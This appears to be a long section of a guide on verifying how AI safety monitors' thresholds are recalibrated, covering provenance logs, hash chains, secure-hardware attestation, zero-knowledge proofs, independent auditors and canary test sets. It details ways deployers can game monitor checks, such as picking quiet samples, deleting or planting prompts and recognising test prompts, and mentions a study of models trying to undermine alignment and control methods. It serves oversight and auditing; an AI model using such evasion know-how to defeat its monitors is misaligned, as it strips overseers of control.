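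Comparing text is harder than comparing loan applications. The fairness experiments mostly used tables with columns such as age and income, where the distance between two records has an obvious meaning. Lafargue and colleagues warn that their distances may not capture similarity of meaning between pieces of text, and suggest first converting the text into numbers that capture it. An inspector who counts high scores avoids this problem because the monitor has already reduced each prompt to one number.

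If a deployer draws twenty honest samples and submits the one whose threshold produces the fewest alarms, no test of that sample alone will reliably catch it. An inspector with the full pool could compute the true false-positive rate at that threshold and reject the sample if the rate falls outside the range that covers 95% of honest samples, about 0.5% to 1.7%. The quietest of twenty would still pass about 60% of the time. A deployer who knows the test can also run it privately and submit the quietest sample that passes, so the deployer must commit to the data before computing any thresholds.

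All these comparisons also depend on the pool being complete. If the deployer deletes low-scoring prompts from its logs before the inspector arrives, high-scoring prompts will make up too large a share of both the pool and the sample, so the two will still match.

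## Proving which data a monitor was recalibrated on

An inspector trying to catch a deployer that deletes prompts from its logs needs a record that the deployer made earlier and cannot rewrite without detection. Provenance means a checkable record of where data came from, who labelled them and what anyone did to them afterwards. For a recalibrated monitor, that record has to support five claims.

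| Claim | What the deployer asserts | What a false claim could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The prompts came from the stated source, such as February's traffic | Prompts from an attacker, or from another organisation |
| Time | The sampling rule and the set existed before anyone computed a threshold | Redrawing until a quiet sample turns up |
| Completeness | Nobody dropped entries from the traffic or the sample | Deleted prompts |
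| Labelling | A named person or model gave each label under a stated policy | Flipped labels, or labels from another policy |
| Use | These data produced the threshold now running | A threshold typed in by hand, or a clean file kept for inspectors |

A deployer may have good evidence that all 1,000 prompts used for recalibration came from February's traffic, but none that they were selected fairly. Someone could have discarded the 500 least convenient prompts first.

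Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "We recalibrated on representative data" specifies none of these. An outsider could check a more specific claim, such as "the threshold in force since 3 March is the tenth-highest score among 1,000 prompts from February's log that reviewers labelled harmless under version 4 of the policy." Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. One proven exception is enough to contradict a claim, but supporting it requires records that would have revealed any exception. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a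 given claim.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

A deployer can commit to a file without showing it by publishing the file's hash. When the deployer hands over the file a year later, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If the prompts are short, an outsider might guess one and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the deployer should add a long random number to each prompt before hashing.

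A hash chain protects a log that keeps growing. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks every later link. The deployer could still edit the entry and recompute the rest of the chain, so someone outside the company must hold a recent hash as a checkpoint.

### A procedure for recalibration

The following procedure would give a deployer evidence for all five claims when it resets a threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts.

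1. Before collecting anything, write down the period, the sample size, the grounds for excluding a prompt and the target false-positive rate. Give an outsider a copy.
2. Log each prompt in a hash chain as it arrives. Every day, send the latest hash and the number of entries to the outsider.
3. When the period ends, use a random seed that nobody could have predicted, such as the numbers from a lottery draw named in advance. Hash the seed together with each entry's number, sort the entries by the result and take the first 1,100. Anyone with the log can repeat the draw.
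4. Publish the hash of those 1,100 prompts before running any of them through the monitor.
5. Have reviewers label the prompts without seeing the monitor's scores, and sign each label together with the date and the policy version. The first 1,000 that they label harmless become the recalibration set. If an AI model does the labelling, record its exact version and instructions.
6. Save the model, the monitor's weights and the code, along with their hashes, so that someone else can repeat the computation. Scores can differ slightly between chips, so state in advance how closely a repeat must match.
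7. Log the old threshold, the new one, the time, the hash of the set and the name of whoever approved the change.
8. Run the old and new monitors side by side on the same traffic for a week, and keep the prompts on which they disagree. For a probe, making this comparison after a model update means running the old model too.

Drawing the seed late removes the chance to pick among honest samples. It also forces an insider to plant more prompts. If the month's log holds 100,000 prompts, about one in a hundred reaches the set, so an insider who wants ten planted prompts there must get roughly 1,000 into the log, compared with ten if they could edit the finished set.

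### What a signed log cannot show

The hardest claim to support is that the log is complete, because no test of the log alone can reveal entries that were never recorded. Zhao proves this for logs of AI agents' actions, and the argument also applies to logs of prompts. Suppose users send 100,000 prompts and the deployer logs them all. If users instead send 100,500 and the deployer's software skips 500, the log can be identical, with every hash and signature valid.

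The remedy is a second record that the deployer's monitoring team does not write. Few systems seem to have one. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents, and in all of them only the software under audit wrote its record. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers omitted or invented entries in such a log 28 times. A hash chain over the log caught none of the changes, while a log kept outside the software caught them all.

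Entries also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that 9.66% of records were silently lost when two processes wrote to one log at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies, because every remaining link is intact. It adds that completeness is hardest to maintain when a system is under stress. For a monitor, that could be during an attack or a rush of new users, when the traffic is least like the rest of the month's.

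A deployer could check its prompt log against records from its billing system or from a network gateway that another team runs. The gateway would count requests and store a hash of each. The comparison would reveal prompts missing from the log and logged prompts that no user sent. A manager in charge of both teams could still have both sets of records altered, so a count held by a customer or a cloud provider is better evidence.

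A reviewer's signature on a label is useful only if others can tie the signing key to that reviewer and find out when someone has stolen or replaced the key. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) makes this point about signatures in general, drawing on Sigstore, a system for signing software.

### Proving calibration without revealing the model

An inspector cannot repeat the computation if the vendor keeps the monitor's weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof can be used instead, because it lets one party prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) used such proofs to show that a hidden model's confidence scores were genuine.

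A lender whose model refers uncertain cases to a slow manual review can retrain the model to be unsure about people the lender would rather not serve. In one experiment, researchers targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. They trained the model to assign about 60% probability to the correct answer for this group, so it still predicted correctly but with little confidence. Overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found nothing wrong.

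The manipulation shows up in the model's calibration, in the statistical sense, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The proof checks for this in three steps:

1. The provider commits to the model, then proves for each reference case that this model produced the stated probabilities.
2. The provider sorts the cases into bins by confidence and keeps hidden running totals for each bin.
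3. The provider proves that in every bin

$$\big|\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}\big| \le \alpha$$

where α is a tolerance that the auditor sets. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. In the loan experiment, accuracy and confidence differed by about 11 percentage points in the bin that the attack had targeted. A failed test is a reason to investigate, not proof of bad faith, since honest models can be badly calibrated too.

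Rabanser and colleagues measured the resources required on a laptop and estimated those for the image model. The last column scales their figures up to 1,000 cases.

| Task | Model | Time per case | Data exchanged per case | Time for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data points | Small network | 0.033 s | 441 KB | 33 seconds |
| Loan repayment | Small network | 0.42 s | 2.79 MB | 7 minutes |
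| Income | Small network | 0.73 s | 4.84 MB | 12 minutes |
| Age from a photograph | ResNet-50 | 333 s | 1.27 GB | Almost 4 days |

A provider could use the same building blocks to prove that at most ten of 1,000 agreed prompts reach a monitor's threshold, though Rabanser and colleagues did not try this. If the monitor is a linear probe, its own part of the proof takes little computation. But the provider would also have to prove that the activations came from the language model, which is at least hundreds of times larger than ResNet-50. Size is also a problem for a guard model with billions of weights.

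The method's key assumption is that the auditor supplies the reference cases. It also works with a hidden set that the provider supplies, but then the auditor has to trust the provider to choose representative cases. The provider could choose easy ones and pass with a valid proof.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter from outside. The chip hashes the program as it loads. It then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains this hash and any hashes the program supplies of its inputs and outputs. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

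This is the most practical evidence for the claim of use. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a safety filter and its settings inside such an area on Amazon's cloud, so that each of an AI agent's replies could carry proof that the filter had checked it. Verification failed every time they altered the filter's code, the reply or the attestation. If the measured settings include the monitor's threshold, changing the threshold also changes the hash.

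Replies took 34% longer on average, and the machine cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they ran, caught only 54% of unsafe cases in their test, and a dishonest developer can look for ways around a filter whose code is public.

Hardware can also link a dataset to what a program computed from it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests to the data, the operation and the resulting model for tasks such as fine-tuning. Training reads large datasets from ordinary disks in random order, so *PAL\*M* uses a hash that doesn't depend on the order. The overhead was under 11% for common operations on recent Intel and NVIDIA chips. A deployer could use the same approach to attest that a given program read a dataset with a given hash and returned a threshold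 of 2.33.

Older hardware is much slower. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a protected area without a graphics processor, and had the results signed for publication in a public log. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on a similar unprotected machine and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Running 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each in the protected area would cost about $6 but take about 15 hours. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in memory, and a probe's threshold computed on a compressed copy might be wrong for the full model.

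All three systems require trust in the company that makes the hardware or runs the cloud service. According to SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security*, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a machine can extract the keys used to sign attestations. An attestation from a deployer's own server room is therefore weaker evidence than one from a cloud provider with no stake in the monitor.

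### Proofs of training data

An inspector can check how a monitor's threshold was reset by repeating the process, because scoring 1,000 prompts takes little time. Refitting the monitor on a million labelled passages takes more computation, and researchers have developed ways to prove which data was used in training.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a two-stage system, ZkAudit. First, the provider commits to the training data and the finished weights, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model's training data came from approved sources.

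These proofs are slow to produce. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving for each step of fine-tuning a language model, or about five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. Checking the finished proof takes less than a fifth of a second. The paper also notes that secure hardware alone cannot settle disputes about which data someone used. The hardware can attest that a program read a file with a certain hash, but not where the file came from.

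*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces the full proof with spot checks. At every step, the trainer commits to the data used and to a compact fingerprint of the model before and after. The system picks some steps at random and replays them. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory.

If the system replays each step with probability *p*, the chance that it misses all *k* false steps is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When it replays 1% of steps, it has a 5% chance of missing all 300 false steps, but a 99% chance of missing a single one. Liu and Sharma designed the fingerprints to reveal small, isolated changes as well. Their records can also show that a particular example was not used, so a deployer could demonstrate that its test prompts were not used in a refit. The fast version of the system depends on the trainer being unable to alter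 or imitate disguised software running on the trainer's own machine.

### Seals on scales and fuel pumps

Shopkeepers and filling stations also adjust instruments that affect their own income. US weights and measures authorities deal with this through NIST's *Handbook 44* (2026), a code first published in 1949 for commercial measuring equipment. NIST cannot impose the code, but many state and local authorities adopt it.

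The code requires electronic devices to have either a seal that must be broken before any adjustment that could harm accuracy, or an approved alternative such as an audit trail. For some devices with removable memory, the alternative is an event logger with a counter that runs from 000 to 999. The logger records which setting changed, when it changed, and its new value. Software updates that affect measurement also count as adjustments.

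*Inspecting Equipment with Audit Trails* (Williams, 2003) describes how inspectors print an audit trail, compare the current settings with earlier ones, and weigh any differences alongside test results and complaints. In Canada, inspectors following Industry Canada's *Field Inspection Manual* write down the counter readings for later reference.

A monitor's settings could easily include a counter of this kind. If it read 14 at the last inspection and reads 34 at this one, but the deployer reports only one recalibration, 19 changes remain unexplained. The counter would not record thresholds that an engineer computed but never installed.

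Under the code, a business also fails to maintain its equipment properly if most of its devices err in its favour. Anyone who adjusts a device must bring the error as close to zero as practicable, rather than to the edge of the tolerance that suits them. Inspectors could apply the same idea to a deployer's past recalibrations. If a deployer sets a threshold honestly using 1,000 prompts, the false-positive rate will be below a 1% target slightly more than half the time, so ten recalibrations in a row below the target would happen by chance only about once in 450.

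An inspector can test a shopkeeper's scale with a certified weight, without knowing what the shopkeeper used to adjust it. A monitor can't be tested the same way because there is no certified set of harmless and harmful prompts, so it matters more where the monitor's data came from.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the school that borrowed its prompts from a hospital follows the whole procedure. It draws the hospital's prompts at random, its own staff sign every label, and secure hardware attests to the computation. All five claims are true, but the threshold is still far too high for pupils' questions. The record helps only if someone reads the entry for origin and asks whether nurses' prompts resemble pupils' prompts. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar limit: as they removed more of the affected group from the reference set, their test got worse at detecting the manipulation, even though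 the cryptography worked perfectly.

Data can also be corrupt before they reach the log. Suppose that, during the month being sampled, ordinary users send a deployer's chatbot 100,000 harmless prompts, and the deployer's staff send it another 2,000 harmless questions about malware that the monitor scores highly. About 20 of the 1,000 sampled prompts will come from staff, which is enough to raise the threshold above the scores of nearly everything ordinary users write. The sample is still drawn fairly from an accurate log, and the gateway's count matches the log because the staff really did send those prompts.

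In this case the log is more useful afterwards, in an investigation. If it stores account identifiers and times, an investigator can see that the high-scoring prompts came from one office, remove them and recompute the threshold. Without the identifiers, the investigator might have to discard the whole recalibration set.

### Privacy and cost

A log of full prompts with account identifiers can expose users' health, work and private lives. A deployer can limit this risk by encrypting the contents and disclosing only the entries that an inspector needs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, works this way, though it does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. To check a threshold, an inspector could read the ten or twenty highest-scoring prompts and see only the scores of the rest. Zhao recommends that the second record also keep only the fields needed to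 decide the claim.

Deleting prompts makes it harder to prove which data was used. If a user asks the deployer to erase a prompt, the deployer can delete the text and the random number hashed with it but keep the hash, so the hash chain can still be verified. But nobody can score that prompt again. The deployer should log each deletion with the prompt's last score, because many deletions among the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring prompts would move the next threshold.

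Hashing and signing cost little. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to add less than a millisecond per event. Reviewers' time and running two monitors side by side cost more, but a careful deployer would pay for both anyway. A small company can therefore afford a hash chain, an outside checkpoint and a counter. Secure hardware is worth paying for when customers cannot otherwise tell which monitor is running. Zero-knowledge proofs currently make sense only for small monitors whose vendor will neither reveal the weights nor run them on hardware the customer trusts.

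## Independent checks on recalibration

Even a complete and honest record of a recalibration is useful only if someone with no reason to overlook problems reads it. The reviewers of JPMorgan's new risk model worked for the bank. A checker's independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them, who draws the sample and who may publish the findings.

A deployer that chooses its own checker can replace a strict one with a lenient one. If it also pays the checker, the checker has a reason to keep the deployer happy. A deployer that draws the sample can pick prompts likely to produce a good result. If it controls publication, it can withhold a bad result, and outsiders can't tell whether the check failed or never happened.

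A checker can be financially independent of the deployer but still rely on it for data, or the reverse. University researchers might take no money from a deployer yet test only the prompts it gives them, while a paid auditor might draw its own sample from the full traffic log. The auditor would learn more about the monitor, but the deployer could hire a different firm next time if it disliked the findings.

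### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay independent checkers comes from factory audits. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when someone else chose and paid the auditors.

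The old system had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike them off for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably didn't collect all the required samples.

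The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, most of them in textiles, during 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. A second team re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically six days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

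| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often auditors reported a reading within the legal limit than re-checks did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by 81%. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. One measure of organic waste in their water fell by about half, but the average effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits didn't rise significantly.

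Duflo and colleagues also raised the number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a randomly chosen half of a larger group of plants. The regulator sent these plants more than twice as many citations, but it did not significantly increase costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly.

Because the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and re-checked all at once, the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Even under the new system, about 30% of plants submitted no audit report. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which funded the study, attributes the adoption partly to local conditions. Courts were already supervising pollution control, the regulator had taken part in the research from the start, and even the factories and auditors agreed that the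 old audits didn't work.

### What carries over to monitors

Re-checking should work better for monitors than for factories, whose pollution can change between the audit and the re-check. A deployer can save a monitor, its model and its prompts so that a second team can repeat the same test. Labels are harder to re-check because careful reviewers can disagree. The second team should apply the deployer's written policy and treat errors in one direction as more suspicious than a few scattered disagreements.

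Central payment could also work for checks on AI monitors. A regulator or industry body could collect a standard fee from each deployer and pay the checkers itself. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can yet check an AI monitor, whereas in Gujarat more certified auditors applied than the researchers needed. Deployers also have good reason not to give a randomly chosen firm access to their users' conversations.

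Honest reports matter most when someone can act on them. The researchers think pollution fell because plants expected the regulator to penalise them once auditors reported truthfully. A deployer might have less reason to improve its monitor, because the law rarely sets clear duties for recalibration.

Many of Gujarat's false readings also fell just below the limit, a pattern that inspectors could look for elsewhere. If a regulator required monitors to catch at least 80% of harmful test prompts and many deployers reported 81%, it should re-check the results.

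### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the checker does | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of records | Repeats the sampling and the threshold calculation | A threshold that doesn't follow from the recorded data | Wrong labels, and traffic that nobody logged |
| Relabelling | Labels a random share of the recalibration set again | Careless or false labels | Correctly labelled prompts that don't represent the traffic |
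| Canary test | Runs secret labelled prompts through the recalibrated monitor | A fall in detection, whatever caused it | Kinds of harm missing from the secret prompts |
| Prior approval | Carries out some of these checks before the change takes effect | The same problems, before they affect users | Whatever the chosen checks miss |

Reviewing records costs the least. Relabelling takes longer but tests whether the labels are correct, which the records can't prove. If ten of 1,000 prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful, a checker who relabels a random 100 has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Relabelling 200, the same share as in Gujarat, raises the chance to about 89%. Labellers also have a reason to be careful, because they don't know which labels the checker will pick.

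Requiring prior approval can cause harmful delays. After the worst model update in Shire and Kim's experiments, the monitor flagged 15% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. At 100,000 harmless prompts a day, that is 14,000 extra false alarms for each day the deployer waits for permission to fix the threshold, and some deployers would turn the monitor off.

A checker could avoid most of this delay by agreeing on a rule in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. If a quick canary test shows that detection has fallen by no more than, say, three percentage points, the new threshold would take effect immediately but would expire after a week unless the checker approves it. A larger fall would need approval first. The limit should apply to the total fall since the last full review, not to each change.

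### Canary sets

A canary set is a set of labelled cases that the checker keeps secret and uses to test the monitor after a change. It is most useful when it contains enough harmful prompts from each category. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful prompts in each of ten equally common categories, and a recalibration halves its detection rate in one of them. Overall detection falls only from 60% to 57%, which is about the size of an ordinary chance difference between two sets of 500 prompts. But with 50 prompts from the affected category, the checker would see the number caught fall from about 30 to 15.

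Shire and Kim built a canary set with 47 to 99 harmful prompts in each of three categories. They tested it on updated models in which a probe's detection rate had fallen by at least 10 percentage points in one category. The canary set flagged all eight cases, while the probe's overall AUROC and estimated false-positive rate gave no warning in at least three of them. The canary set was less reliable for estimating the size of the loss, coming within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure in only five of nine cases.

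This is encouraging but weak evidence. Shire and Kim designed the canary test after seeing the damage it was meant to find, and nobody tested it against an adversary who knew about it. It raised no false alarms in 603 trials on undamaged updates, but only because the researchers set its trigger point using those trials. Their prompts also came from public datasets, so a real checker would have to write or collect new ones.

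The prompts are hard to keep secret because the checker has to send them through the deployer's system, which may log them. A deployer that saves them can make sure its monitor catches them next time. The simplest protection is to use each prompt once. With 1,000 prompts and 100 per test, a checker can test ten recalibrations.

The checker could instead send the prompts from ordinary user accounts, so they look like normal traffic. But a user who receives a refusal usually can't tell whether the monitor blocked the request or the model declined it, so the checker still needs to see the monitor's alarms, which the deployer controls.

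### When the deployer falsifies its answers

A deployer that knows which prompts are test prompts can make the monitor raise an alarm on each one. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case reported by Reuters in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertising library for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up, which made its advertising look cleaner than it was.

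A company can mislead an outside checker with a few false answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a company can hide a one-percentage-point difference in how it treats two groups by changing two answers out of 400. Similarly, if a checker sends 400 harmful prompts and a monitor catches 228 (57%), the deployer can report 60% by falsifying 12 answers.

The checker can set a trap by including some prompts for which it already knows the monitor's true answer. With a moderation service that returns its verdicts, for example, the checker can first send these prompts as an ordinary customer. If the checker includes *k* such prompts, and the deployer falsifies *m* of its *n* answers, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

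$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

where *q* is the chance that the deployer fails to recognise a trap. The table uses 400 prompts, 50 of them traps.

| Falsified answers | Reported detection rate | Chance of catching the deployer if it recognises no traps | Chance if it recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 39% | 22% |
| 12 | 60% | 78% | 53% |
| 52 | 70% | 99.9% | 97% |

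This method is good at exposing large lies but not small ones, so a deployer that has narrowly missed a required detection rate has the best chance of cheating without being caught.

Godinot and colleagues propose making small lies harder by hiding which answers count. The deployer might have to answer 10,000 prompts, of which the checker uses only 400. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval lets the checker collect those 400 answers without revealing which it chose. The deployer would have to falsify about 450 of the 10,000 answers to be 95% sure that at least 12 false ones fall among the 400. With 50 traps among the 400, the chance of catching the deployer rises from 78% to about 90%. Running 10,000 prompts through a monitor takes little effort, so this could suit a large deployer.

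### What the checker has to know already

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study auditors who judge whether a company's answers are plausible, for example by comparing them with correct labels the auditors collected themselves. A company whose model treats two groups unequally may have to give some wrong answers to look fair, but too many would make the auditor suspicious.

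Checking whether a company's answers look fair and plausible provably fails if the company knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible. The company can then submit a set of answers that passes both tests, as long as one exists. An auditor who relies entirely on a public dataset therefore has no protection against manipulation, while one with a private dataset can catch some of it.

Correct labels are much less useful for catching a deployer that exaggerates its monitor's detection rate. When the deployer changes a miss on a harmful prompt to an alarm, the altered answer matches the correct label, so checking against the labels makes the monitor look better. To catch this, the checker has to know how the monitor really behaves, either from traps like those above or from running its own copy.

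### Changes after the audit

A deployer can also answer every question honestly and then change the monitor. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company can go after passing a fairness audit. They assume that its new model must give the same answers as the old one on the cases the auditor checked but can give any answers elsewhere. If the auditor checks at most *B* cases, the company can widen the gap between two groups' approval rates by at least

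$$\max\left(\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of cases where changing the answer would widen the gap, and *s*ₘₐₓ is the size of the larger group. Suppose a lender approves half of each of two groups of 1,000 people. It can widen the gap by rejecting the 500 approved people in one group and approving the 500 rejected people in the other, so *N* is 1,000. If an auditor checks 400 of these cases, a gap of up to 60 percentage points is still possible. If the auditor checks 900, the gap can be at most 10 points.

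The formula assumes a model flexible enough to memorise the audited cases. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with real models, companies could do less damage than the formula allows, but larger audits didn't eliminate the problem.

A threshold re-set gives a deployer much less freedom than a refit, because a single number decides every case. If a new threshold gives the same answers on 400 test prompts, it must lie above the score of the highest-scoring prompt the monitor missed and no higher than that of the lowest-scoring prompt it caught. On the bell curves used earlier, those two scores are typically about 0.01 apart. A refit can change the scores of untested prompts with far fewer constraints. Checkers should therefore test a refitted monitor in full, as if it were new, but a short test may be enough after a re-set.

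### Proposals for auditing AI companies

The most detailed recent proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), covers AI companies as a whole. It calls for outside auditors to verify what developers of the most capable AI systems say about safety and security, and defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information the company provides. At the highest, they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The paper recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for these developers generally, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

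Several of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations suit recalibration. They recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and that contracts be standardised to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding that a monitor catches 57% of harmful prompts, for example, would lapse at the next recalibration. They also propose reviews after major events, such as new releases, and automated checks for changes in a system's configuration. Those checks could cover the monitor's threshold.

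### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside two leading AI companies. In October, Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto them.

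These redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

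A similar right would be valuable to anyone checking a monitor. A deployer has good reason to keep the monitor's threshold and the prompts it missed secret, since both could help attackers. The checker could still publish the monitor's detection rate before and after each recalibration and say whether the deployer had withheld anything important.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could use,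 provided the delay has a fixed limit.

OpenAI's description is broad enough to include how it recalibrates its monitors, but at least two of the individual assignments focus on other questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to align and control them. Of that pilot's four topics, the closest to monitoring is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

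In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gives the coverage of a company's monitors as an example of something that testing a finished model cannot reveal. A monitor can cover every deployment and still have a badly placed threshold, so evaluators would have to check both coverage and threshold. No evaluator at either company appears to have published a check of a monitor's recalibration data. A six-week visit could also fall between two recalibrations.

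NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access, and that researchers said the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that their access doesn't meet the promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give little weight to their findings.

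Both companies chose their own evaluators and can restrict what those evaluators publish. The arrangements are also voluntary, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Cost, privacy and capture

Proper audits and re-checks in Gujarat added about $580 a year to the cost of auditing each plant. That figure doesn't transfer directly to AI. The work of checking an AI monitor doesn't grow with the deployer's traffic, because the number of prompts needed depends on the precision the checker wants. Relabelling 200 prompts at a minute each takes a little over three hours, whether the deployer has a thousand users or a hundred million, so a small deployer pays much more per user for the same check.

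Different checks expose different amounts of private data. A canary test can use prompts that the checker wrote, so nobody outside the company has to read users' conversations. Relabelling requires reading real prompts, but the checker can do this on the deployer's premises after the deployer has removed names and other identifying details. The checker should then confirm that removing these details hasn't changed whether a prompt counts as harmful.

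Independent checkers can come to share the interests of the companies they check. Economists call this capture. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at the same plant, but false reports were still widespread, so rotation alone is a weak defence. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

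A regulator could also test the checkers directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical way to check a watcher, which is to add $20 to a cash register and see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought the equivalent would be impractical for factories because it would mean asking some plants to pollute more. It is easy with recalibration data, because the regulator could give a checker a copy of a recalibration set with ten false labels and see whether the checker finds them, without affecting the monitor in use.

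### Checks for small and large deployers

A small deployer should first protect itself against mistakes and unexpected changes by its vendor. The school from the earlier examples could ask someone at another school to relabel its 20 highest-scoring prompts and a random 50 of the rest, which would take about an hour and ten minutes. It could also write 50 prompts about self-harm, keep them out of the recalibration set and run them after each of the vendor's updates. If the monitor caught 40 of them before an update and 28 after, the school should ask the vendor what changed.

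These prompts don't need much secrecy while the school is looking only for accidents. But if the vendor trains its monitor on customers' traffic, the monitor may learn to catch these specific prompts, so the school should replace some of them regularly. Several schools could share the work of writing prompts and pay one checker for all of them. The checker should give each school a different selection, so that a leak at one doesn't spoil the test for the others.

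A large developer that runs its own model and monitor needs stronger checks because it controls every step of recalibration. An outside body should choose and pay the checker. The checker would draw samples from the full log and hide the test prompts in a larger set. Changes that lower detection by more than an agreed margin should wait for approval. A second team should re-check a random share of the checker's work.

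A full test with 100 new canary prompts for each of ten categories of harm would use up 1,000 prompts. At a minute per prompt, two people could each label the full set independently in about 17 hours, although writing good prompts would take longer. A developer that recalibrates every month would need 12,000 prompts a year. It could reduce that number by running the full test only after refits and model updates, and using 20 prompts per category to check for large losses after routine threshold resets.
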